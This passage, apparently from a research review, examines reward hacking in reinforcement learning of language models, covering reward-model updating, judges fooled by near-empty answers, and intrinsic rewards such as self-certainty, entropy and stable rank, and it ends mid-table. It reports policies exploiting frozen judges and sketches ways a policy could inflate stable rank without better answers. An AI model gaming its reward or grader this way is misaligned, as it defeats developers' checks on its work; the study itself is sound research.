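New labels can remove the reward model errors that ensembles and ceilings only work around. If a policy starts padding its answers because the reward model favours length, annotators can compare some padded answers with shorter ones. If they prefer the shorter ones, retraining on those comparisons corrects the error the policy is exploiting. Early work on human feedback retrained reward models periodically in this way. Coste and colleagues kept theirs fixed and left open whether ensembles would still help under periodic retraining.

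The obstacle is getting enough labels. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences written by language models as a scalable substitute for human ones, and cites a method that gets them from an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained. Wang and colleagues object in their survey of reward hacking that the policy can then learn to exploit the labelling model's blind spots.

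Mathematics offers another supply, because a reference answer can help to label new rollouts automatically. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, used this to update the reward model at every step of training. Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters, reads the problem, the reference answer and a rollout, and estimates whether the rollout is correct. Each training step then has two parts:

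1. The policy writes 16 rollouts per problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. A rule-based checker picks out a rollout whose final answer is correct. A second language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. The reward model then trains on the pair with the same loss as for human comparisons.

The checker suits this job because the answers it accepts are usually correct (96% in a preliminary test). It accepted only 63% of all correct answers in that test, mostly because it failed to recognise unusual formats.

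For Llama 3.2 1B, the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated with the policy | 42.7% |

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern. After training with the frozen reward model, its five scores average 29% (the paper reports 38.9%), down from about 55%. Around step 120 of that run, the reward jumped to nearly 1 while accuracy collapsed. In the run with an updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5.

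The updates barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, which stayed near 89.7% and fluctuated by less than half a point. Updating the reward model nevertheless prevented the ruinous results of training against a fixed one, presumably because the updates removed the particular errors that the policy had begun to exploit.

But the gain over the checker alone was only half a point, and the method needs the checker and the reference answers anyway. *Cooper* therefore shows that a learned judge can be repaired in a field where developers could often do without one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to tasks without clear criteria for correctness.

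A learned reward model can change with the policy. This matters for one argument in favour of intrinsic rewards, which is that a reward read from the policy's current weights is never a fixed target. If updating the reward along with the policy is what helps, the benefit isn't unique to intrinsic rewards.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes simply from changing the reward model. The updates in *Cooper* add outside information about which answers are correct, and the experiment has no condition in which the reward model changes without it. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. The reference answers in *Cooper* may prevent this, but an intrinsic reward has no equivalent.

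### Language models as judges

Developers can also use a general language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, the policy's answer and often a reference answer, then outputs yes or no, sometimes after reasoning. Unlike a rule-based checker, it can handle answers in unexpected formats.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious weakness in their LLM judge when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that introduce a solution, without the solution itself. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these answers correct even though it was given the reference answer.

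They then tried ten near-empty responses, some only a punctuation mark, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Every acceptance was a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate and the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
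| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest models. The more lasting lesson is that ordinary tests can miss this failure. Qwen2.5 72B accepted most of the near-empty responses even though it was 94.3% accurate on a standard benchmark for judges and agreed closely with human graders. Like the held-out comparisons for a reward model, such a benchmark leaves out the answers that a policy learns to write during training.

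Having judges reason before giving a verdict did not reliably help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this with two judges, taking a majority vote over five verdicts. The average rate for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its rate on grade-school arithmetic rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. The 7B model's average rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, worked far better in mathematics, cutting the 72B model's rate on the arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. On open-domain reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see the question to assess those answers.

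The other fix was more training data. They took 20,000 problems from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o mini write a new solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled that sentence wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. Fine-tuning on the combined data brought the 7B judge's average rate down to 0.1% and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary answers. Most of that improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, and the truncated answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

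The low rates were measured on a fixed list of responses, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The same paper reports more phrases that triggered false positives, found by searching for text similar to the known ones. It leaves open whether phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, would also work. A developer may have to repeat the repair whenever a policy produces a new response that triggers false positives.

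### What repair costs

The repairs differ a good deal in what they require beyond an ordinary reward model.

| Repair | Additional labels | Additional compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | None | Five fine-tuning runs and five scores per rollout; also five pretraining runs for the more diverse kind |
| Calibration or threshold | None | Sampling and scoring reference answers for each prompt |
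| Fresh comparisons | New judgements in every round | Retraining in every round |
| Co-updating, as in *Cooper* | A reference answer for each problem | One rewritten answer per problem and a reward-model update at every step |
| Truncated answers as negatives | None from people | Writing 20,000 answers and fine-tuning the judge once |

Collecting the original labels already takes work. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on 46,000 prompts, each with a pair of answers labelled by simulated annotators. Grading every step of a solution gives more information per answer but takes far more annotation. Yang and colleagues describe methods that estimate step grades automatically from sampled continuations, and cite a finding that these grades are often worse than human ones.

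Developers could buy fewer labels by labeling only the examples on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. But according to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

An intrinsic reward needs none of these labels, but beating a frozen reward model isn't enough to justify using one. In mathematics with reference answers, the rule-based checker came within about half a point of *Cooper* without any reward model, so an intrinsic reward can save only the cost of the reference answers. It could save much more on open-ended writing, where every new round of comparisons needs annotators. There, it should be compared with an ensemble of reward models that has capped scores and regular new labels.

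## The case for rewarding confidence and agreement

In the spring of 2025, several groups of researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with no reference answers and no reward model. They rewarded a model for being confident or for agreeing with itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Labels are expensive, and people will struggle to provide reliable ones once models outperform them.
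2. A learned reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy can learn to exploit it.
3. A model is more confident when it is right, and its answers to the same question agree more often.
4. Rewarding confidence or agreement should therefore make the model more accurate, with no separate judge for it to fool.

The cost of labels is easy to confirm. Zhao and colleagues, who call their method Intuitor, note that even automatic checks depend on people, because someone has to write expert solutions to mathematics problems or thorough test suites for programs. The claim that people will lose the ability to judge models' work is a forecast. If it comes true, developers will need another signal, but that wouldn't show that confidence is the right one. Judges are often fixed, but they don't have to be, as *Cooper* showed.

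Most of the argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that confidence is linked to correctness. For GRPO, the link has to hold among rollouts for the same problem. Suppose a model is more confident on easy problems than on hard ones, but equally confident in its right and wrong attempts at any one problem. Its confidence would predict accuracy well across a whole test, but it would be useless as a GRPO reward because subtracting the group's mean removes the differences between problems.

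The most relevant evidence comes from Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), who used several confidence measures to pick the best of N answers to a question in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. Of these measures, self-certainty best separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and it gave the highest accuracy when N was large. Zhao and colleagues also found that correct answers to 500 mathematics problems had significantly higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, but they pooled answers to different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

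The link between confidence and accuracy also varies within an answer. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, found that confidence late in an answer correlated with accuracy much more strongly than confidence at the start, but confidence in the tokens of the final answer correlated only weakly. Perhaps the preceding reasoning, sound or not, has made the result nearly certain by the time the model writes it down.

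All of this evidence comes from people who proposed these rewards. For the argument to hold, confidence must also remain correlated with correctness under training that deliberately raises confidence, and a correlation measured before that training can't show that it will.

### From probabilities to a reward

Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, and $p_t(j)$ is the probability that the model gives token $j$ at position $t$. If $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of $1/V$, the formula for self-certainty is:

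$$\text{self-certainty}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, so an entropy reward uses its negative. A sequence-probability reward uses the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer, $y_1$ to $y_n$:

$$r_{\text{entropy}}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j),\qquad r_{\text{sequence}}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t(y_t)$$

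Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both of these sums in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Prabhudesai and colleagues divide the entropy sum by $n$, so their reward is an average.

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, single predictions score as follows:

| Prediction | Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy | Log-probability of the top token |
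|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.9997, then 0.0001 three times | 5.52 | 0.003 | −0.0003 |
| Confident | 0.97, then 0.01 three times | 2.08 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Unsure | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.28 | −0.92 |
| Uniform | 0.25 four times | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Self-certainty and entropy depend on the whole prediction, whereas log-probability depends on which token the model then writes. If the model writes the 10% token after the unsure prediction, its log-probability is −2.30 instead of −0.92, but the entropy is still 1.28.

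These rewards also differ in how they treat length. Take a two-token answer with one near-certain and one unsure prediction, then append a confident token that adds nothing useful:

| Reward | Two tokens | With the extra token |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, summed | −0.92 | −0.95 |
| Negative entropy, summed | −1.28 | −1.45 |
| Negative entropy, averaged | −0.64 | −0.48 |
| Self-certainty | 2.82 | 2.57 |

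Each extra token lowers both summed rewards, because it has some entropy and a probability below one, so summing favours short answers. Averaging the entropy reward favours padding, because predictable tokens have entropy close to zero, its minimum, and adding almost any of them raises the average reward.

Self-certainty has no such limit, because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so keeps growing as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens shrink. By this measure, the extra token is less certain than the answer's average, so it lowers the score. This may be why earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues reports that self-certainty is less biased towards long answers than entropy is. But if the extra token is near-certain, lengthening the answer still raises the score, from 2.82 to 3.72.

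Zhao and colleagues saw these biases in training. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for summed log-probability, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy dropped sharply. Averaging the log-probabilities made a smaller model's answers too long. Over two passes through the data, accuracy peaked at about the same level with an entropy reward as with self-certainty. It then fell steadily with the entropy reward, which was biased towards longer answers, but stayed near its peak with self-certainty.

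Majority voting uses only the final answers, not the probabilities. If seven rollouts answer 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 30, the three that answer 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 1.15 and −0.87. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), majority voting discards useful information. Here, 15 has twice as many votes as 9 but gets the same reward. Agarwal and colleagues tried a softer version that rewards each rollout with the fraction of rollouts that gave the same answer, so 12 gets 3/7, 15 gets 2/7, and 9 and 30 get 1/7 each.

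Voting needs short final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it doesn't suit coding, where two correct solutions can look quite different. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* loosens this requirement by rewarding low semantic entropy, which measures disagreement after grouping answers by meaning. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

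### Training on self-certainty

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty as the only reward, using the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set and seven rollouts per problem. They trained comparison models with the same settings, but rewarded them for matching either the true answer or the majority-vote answer. They tested all the models on 500 other MATH problems (MATH500), grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicting a program's output (CRUXEval).

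| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| True answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |

On MATH500, rewarding self-certainty produced about three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding true answers. The remaining gap is 12 problems out of 500, which could be chance. Doubling the number of rollouts per problem to 14 raised the self-certainty score to 64.4%. Majority voting, which uses no true answers, got the same score on this test as rewarding true answers.

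After only ten updates, the self-certainty model scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly higher than its final scores. The model trained with true answers had reached 59.6% and 75.8% by then and kept improving. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from about ten updates on a single unlabelled example, and interprets them more as a reshaping of the model's output distribution than as conventional learning.

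The coding results are more surprising, because none of these models trained on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty generalises better because it rewards the whole answer, not just the final result. They observed models starting to reason in prose before writing a program. But the improvement on LiveCodeBench depended heavily on the KL penalty. With no penalty, the self-certainty model scored 8.1%, lower than before training. It scored 9.0%, 15.3% and 13.0% with penalty strengths of 0.0001, 0.005 and 0.01. The MATH500 score hardly changed across these settings.

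Self-certainty also worked on larger models and other model families. These are the accuracies on MATH:

| Model | Before | Self-certainty | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 83.4% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30.2% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

The OLMo result is useful because anyone can check whether the test problems were in the model's published training data. The coding advantage mostly disappeared in the larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with true answers, and the 14B model scored 30.0% and 29.6%.

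With the original setup, training collapsed at the start for the larger models. The 7B model already tended to solve the given problem and then begin an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues fixed the collapse with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem. The method also failed to improve the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, which answered almost nothing correctly before training. They explain that self-certainty can only work if the model has already learned enough for its preferences to be informative.

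An intrinsic reward can also prepare a model for training with labels. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass with self-certainty followed by one with true answers, compared with 64.4% after two passes with true answers. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards in a single run did not help.

### Voting on unlabelled questions

Majority voting lets a model train on a test's questions without seeing the correct answers. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write 64 answers to each question and uses the most common result as the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those answers.

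On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the experiments, went from 7.9% to 24.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 4.6% to 10.0%. But Mistral Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because the models were trained on the test questions, these scores aren't comparable with ordinary test scores. However, when Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, it also improved on the others.

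The model can surpass the accuracy of its first majority votes, even though it only learns to copy its own majority answers. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, an easier competition, the average accuracy of single answers ended more than 20 points above the initial accuracy of the majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels improving as the model improves. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on majority-vote labels came close to the accuracy it reached when they trained it on the same questions with the true answers.

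Training also worked on AIME, although the majority answer, which served as the label, was initially correct on only 37% of the problems. Even so, 92% of the individual rewards were what the true answer would have given. When the label is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". This happened often because the model's early answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

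The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because rewards can be mostly accurate and still train the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose all 32 rollouts for a problem are wrong, with 5 giving the same answer and the other 27 scattered. The 5 get a reward of 1 and the 27 correctly get 0, so 84% of the rewards are accurate. But GRPO gives the 5 an advantage of 2.32 and the others −0.43, which moves the policy towards the answer those 5 share. If the true answer were the label, all 32 rewards would be 0 and the problem would have no effect on training. High reward accuracy on such problems therefore can't explain why the model improved. The improvement presumably comes from problems where the majority is right, or from changes such as better formatting that help on every problem.

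More votes would correct only some of the wrong labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between error caused by sampling too few rollouts and bias that would remain with unlimited rollouts. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over a few rollouts may pick the right answer by luck, but a vote over very many will almost always pick the wrong one. They note that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

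Voting should therefore help most where the model is already fairly good. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. It gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn as much from harder questions.

### Lowering entropy

Agarwal and colleagues used far more questions and kept them separate from the tests. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. One of their two comparisons with true answers used GRPO, and the other used RLOO, a related method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

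| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Share of rollouts with the same answer | 40.7% |
| Sequence probability | 41.6% |
| Negative token entropy | 42.9% |
| True answers, GRPO | 42.1% |
| True answers, RLOO | 43.9% |

Rewarding negative token entropy also raised the average on two programming benchmarks from 22.3% to 27.0%, compared with 25.4% for GRPO using test results as the reward. Most of the gain in mathematics didn't require reinforcement learning. When Agarwal and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt and adjusted the weights directly to lower its entropy, the mathematics average reached 40.2% with about a thirteenth of the compute.

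The entropy reward barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, whose average on the same five benchmarks rose from 19.6% to 19.9%. Training with true answers raised it to 25.6%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence was unreliable because it was less capable at these tasks to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zuo and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7% by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. However, they trained it on the test questions, so the difference in results may come from the setup as well as the reward.

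Prabhudesai and colleagues call their version of the method RENT. They averaged the entropy over tokens and, like Zuo and colleagues, trained on the test questions, except for GSM8K, which has its own training set. Their best-known result is on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 11.0% to 27.0%. They also compared several rewards on this model across five benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 |
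|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% | 20.0% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Negative entropy | 57.7% | 27.0% |

Rewarding the model only for formatting its answers properly produced about a third of the entropy reward's gain, and random rewards did about as well as the format reward. The entropy reward beat majority voting overall only because of AIME, where it was ahead by about three problems out of 30. On the other four benchmarks, majority voting was ahead by a fraction of a point.

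Zhao and colleagues found entropy less stable than self-certainty, whereas Prabhudesai and colleagues found it more accurate on average. Their different starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues mostly used base models, which are more prone to repeating themselves, and an entropy reward encourages repetition because repetitive text is highly predictable. Prabhudesai and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions.

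### Short runs on questions with known answers

These experiments are strong evidence that a model can improve at mathematics without labels, sometimes as much as it would with them. But the runs were short. The main Intuitor run had 58 updates, about one pass through the data, and the runs for the 7B and 14B models had 117. Agarwal and colleagues used results on a validation set to decide when to stop training early. A developer who chooses the stopping point by accuracy still needs some labelled problems, even though the reward uses none.

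Stopping early also hides what happens when a policy keeps optimising its own confidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that the confidence score resists exploitation if it comes from the current policy rather than a frozen copy, but Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make their own method fail catastrophically.

The forecast that people will be unable to judge models' work also remains untested. Researchers could measure success in these experiments only because they knew the answers. In one of the few tests outside mathematics, science and code, a model had to predict how a particular person would respond to new situations, given statements about that person's values. Agarwal and colleagues found that the token-entropy reward raised accuracy from 65.9% to 66.0%. They suggest that the model's confidence reflected broad values from pretraining, which are of little use for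 predicting an individual's responses.

The comparisons above also omit learned reward models. This matters little in mathematics, because true answers are a more demanding benchmark, but it leaves the case for intrinsic rewards in open-ended writing untested.

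## Internal signals for answers that cannot be checked

Developers mostly use learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, tone and safety, where no reference answer exists. Majority voting can't replace reward models for these qualities, because eight replies to a question about a difficult colleague have no final answer to count. Self-certainty can score any text, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from mathematics and code.

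Researchers have proposed other internal signals that need no final answer. Stable rank is the one most explicitly proposed as a way to address reward hacking. *SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) introduces it as an "annotation-free" measure of quality.

### Stable rank

As a language model reads an answer, it turns every token into a vector called a hidden state. Stacking the last layer's vectors gives a matrix $H$ with one row per token. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, show how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Stable rank compares the total with the dominant direction:

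$$\mathrm{SR}(H)=\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 103/100 = 1.03, because nearly everything lies along one direction. Singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 give 100/25 = 4, because the spread over four directions is even. Stable rank is 1 divided by the dominant direction's share of the sum of squared singular values. Tang and Yang call these squares variances, but the formula doesn't subtract the mean, so anything that all the tokens' vectors have in common adds to the dominant direction.

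They hypothesize that the representations of a good answer spread over more directions than those of a bad one. They cite earlier work showing that accurate language modelling needs high-dimensional representations, and that text gets worse when representations are confined to a narrow cone. The clearest case is a model stuck in a loop. One of their examples starts as advice on PNG files and then repeats the word "Image" over and over, which gives it a low stable rank. An entropy reward tends to encourage such loops.

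### Ranking existing answers

Tang and Yang first tested stable rank on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They predicted that the answer with the higher stable rank would be the preferred one. For comparison, they asked the same models to grade each answer from 1 to 5, or to say whether it was good, taking the probability of "yes" as the score.

| Model | Stable rank | Grade from 1 to 5 | Probability of "yes" | Stable rank, safety only |
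|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | 83.7% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.0% | 37.2% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 70.9% | 42.4% | 66.3% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 56.4% | 58.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.0% | 38.8% | 65.6% | 56.4% |

The headline figure of 84.04% is the best of the five. Guessing would score 50%, but some of the grades score around 40%, which suggests that ties or unreadable grades counted as errors. If so, stable rank's lead on small models is smaller than it looks.

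The safety results weaken the case for replacing a reward model with stable rank. On Llama, stable rank did worse than guessing. On Qwen3 8B, the grades the model gave when asked were right on 87.4% of the safety pairs, 11 percentage points better than stable rank.

Oddly, the exact formula also matters a lot. Effective rank, another standard measure of how widely a matrix spreads over its directions, got only 54.5% on Qwen3 8B. Counting the directions needed to cover 95% of the variance got 61.9%. The layer matters too, since stable rank in the middle layers was close to chance. If good answers generally had higher-dimensional hidden states, these related measures should have worked better. The evidence for this formula and layer also comes from RewardBench's labels, so human judgements helped validate the signal even though training doesn't use them.

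Some of stable rank's accuracy may come from quirks of the benchmark. On the mathematics pairs, effective rank was right only 12.75% of the time, so choosing the answer with the lower effective rank would have been right about 87% of the time, slightly more often than stable rank. Such a crude rule probably works because of a simple difference between the preferred and rejected answers, such as length. But length can't explain all of stable rank's accuracy, which exceeded 84% on both ordinary chat and mathematics pairs. The 95% count was right on 91% of the chat pairs but only 28% of the mathematics pairs, as if it favoured long answers in both.

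Stable rank can also be used to choose among a model's own answers. Tang and Yang sampled 16 answers to each of a set of science and mathematics questions and kept the one with the highest stable rank. Their abstract reports an average gain of 11.3 percentage points over a single greedy answer, but the detailed results show relative gains of 8.5 to 20.5%, or about 3 to 6 points. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, averaged 35.0% with greedy answers, 36.3% with a random choice among the 16 and 41.0% with stable rank. Random choice was the only other selection method they tested, although majority voting would have been possible on most of these questions.

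### Training on stable rank

For reinforcement learning, Tang and Yang used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, on a varied set of prompts with no preference labels. They computed the reward from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the starting model. If they had used the policy's own hidden states, the policy could have raised its reward by changing those states while writing the same text. Using a frozen copy prevents this, but training can still push the policy toward text that the copy scores too highly, as it can with a frozen reward model.

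These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The last column is an Elo rating for open-ended conversation on the WildBench benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Reward | Science and general knowledge | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.3% | 28.0% | 1036 |
| Learned reward model | 31.4% | 27.3% | 1043 |
| Own grade from 1 to 5 | 31.6% | 30.0% | 1041 |
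| Probability of the answer | 33.1% | 29.1% | 1041 |
| Probability of "yes" | 32.4% | 26.0% | 1038 |
| Stable rank | 34.5% | 32.4% | 1062 |

The improvements in the abstract, 10% in science and 19% in mathematics, are relative to the run with the learned reward model. Compared with the untrained model, the gains are 1.2 and 4.4 points. More than half of the mathematics gain comes from AIME 2025, where training raised the number of correct answers from one to four out of 30.

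A second model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 58.5% to 64.7% in mathematics. Most of the improvement came from a benchmark of olympiad problems, where its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 58.5%. But every other reward in the comparison raised accuracy on that benchmark to at least 55%, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on stable rank.

Only the conversation column bears on open-ended answers. By the usual Elo formula, a 26-point lead over the starting model means winning about 54% of comparisons, and a 19-point lead over the reward-model run means winning about 53%. The advantage over the reward-model run is small, and that run used a single 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, with no ensemble or retraining. GPT-4o mini's verdicts may also have biases that a person's wouldn't.

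Training lasted 400 steps for the first model and 300 for the second. Tang and Yang report scores only for the finished models. They report neither a curve of reward against quality during training nor a search for bad text that scores well. The main text gives the KL penalty's strength as 0.01 and the appendix gives 0.04, so it is unclear how tightly the penalty held the policy to its starting point. A few hundred steps did no visible damage on these benchmarks, but the results don't establish whether stable rank resists hacking.

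### What could raise stable rank without improving an answer

No experiment in *SR-GRPO* tests the possibilities that follow. They are reasoning from the formula and from the correlations that Tang and Yang report.

If every token's vector has the same length and points along one of several perpendicular directions, stable rank is the number of tokens divided by the number that point along the most common direction. An answer of 100 tokens with 50 along the most common direction has a stable rank of 2. Adding 50 tokens spread over other directions raises it to 3, even if they add no useful information. Real hidden states are much messier, but a policy might still raise its reward by adding names, figures, foreign words or remarks on unrelated subjects.

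There is some evidence against this. Among the RewardBench answers, erratic jumps between neighbouring sentences correlated with lower stable rank (−0.36). But that correlation describes text that models had already written, and it is weak enough to leave many exceptions that a model could learn to produce during training.

A policy might also increase its reward by omitting information. Stable rank correlated negatively with the number of sentences (−0.37), tokens (−0.29) and conditional words such as "if" and "unless" (−0.16). Tang and Yang interpret this as a preference for dense writing over padding, which would often be correct. However, someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs to know the exceptions.

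A factual error may barely change an answer's stable rank. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg alters one or two tokens, and the hidden states of the other tokens probably change little. If the other rollouts also scored about the same, GRPO's division by the standard deviation could turn the tiny difference between the correct and incorrect versions into a large advantage for either one.

### Typical endings and small gradients

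Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, use hidden states differently. Their method, Latent-GRPO, rewards rollouts whose final hidden states lie close together:

1. Take the current policy's hidden state at the last token of each of eight rollouts, and scale each vector to length one.
2. Average the vectors to find a centre.
3. Recalculate the centre up to five times, giving distant rollouts less weight.
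4. Give the rollout nearest the centre a reward of 1, the farthest 0 and the others something in between.

On one school arithmetic problem, they sampled 1,000 rollouts. The 913 correct ones were on average 0.25 from the centre, and the 34 incorrect ones 1.03. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because over 90% of the rollouts were correct and the centre was bound to be among them. The reward works much like a majority vote with partial credit, so if most rollouts had made the same mistake, the centre would presumably have been among those instead.

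On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen3 4B reached 82.3% with Latent-GRPO, compared with 79.9% when the reward came from true answers and 72.1% when GPT-4o judged the rollouts. In a separate run on mixed reasoning problems, its average over five other benchmarks rose from 78.5% to 81.9%. But the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average fell from 39.5% to 37.2%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 77.6% to 67.3%. Training with Latent-GRPO was about as fast as with true answers and up to about twice as fast as with the GPT-4o judge, which Zhang and colleagues had limited to two requests per second.

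Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended generation for future work. If the policy wrote eight short stories, their centre would probably lie near the most typical ending. The reward would then favour conventional stories, regardless of what the reader wanted.

In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose VIGOR, a method that measures how strongly training on an answer would change the model's weights. It calculates the gradient of the average loss on the answer's tokens, without applying the update, and gives answers with smaller gradients a higher reward.

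This signal is close to a confidence reward. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the probability of the token the model wrote. If the model chooses among four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 and writes the most likely one, the gradient has a length of 0.035. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the length is 0.71. The two signals aren't identical, because the full gradient covers all the weights and contributions from different tokens can partly cancel.

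The cancellation also makes long answers look better. In Wen and colleagues' data, the average gradient norm fell from about 180 at 250 tokens to about 90 at 1,000 tokens. They correct for this by multiplying the norm by the square root of the answer's length, then base the reward on each rollout's rank within its group. Trained on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows:

| Reward | Mathematics average | Coding average |
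|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.6% | 9.7% |
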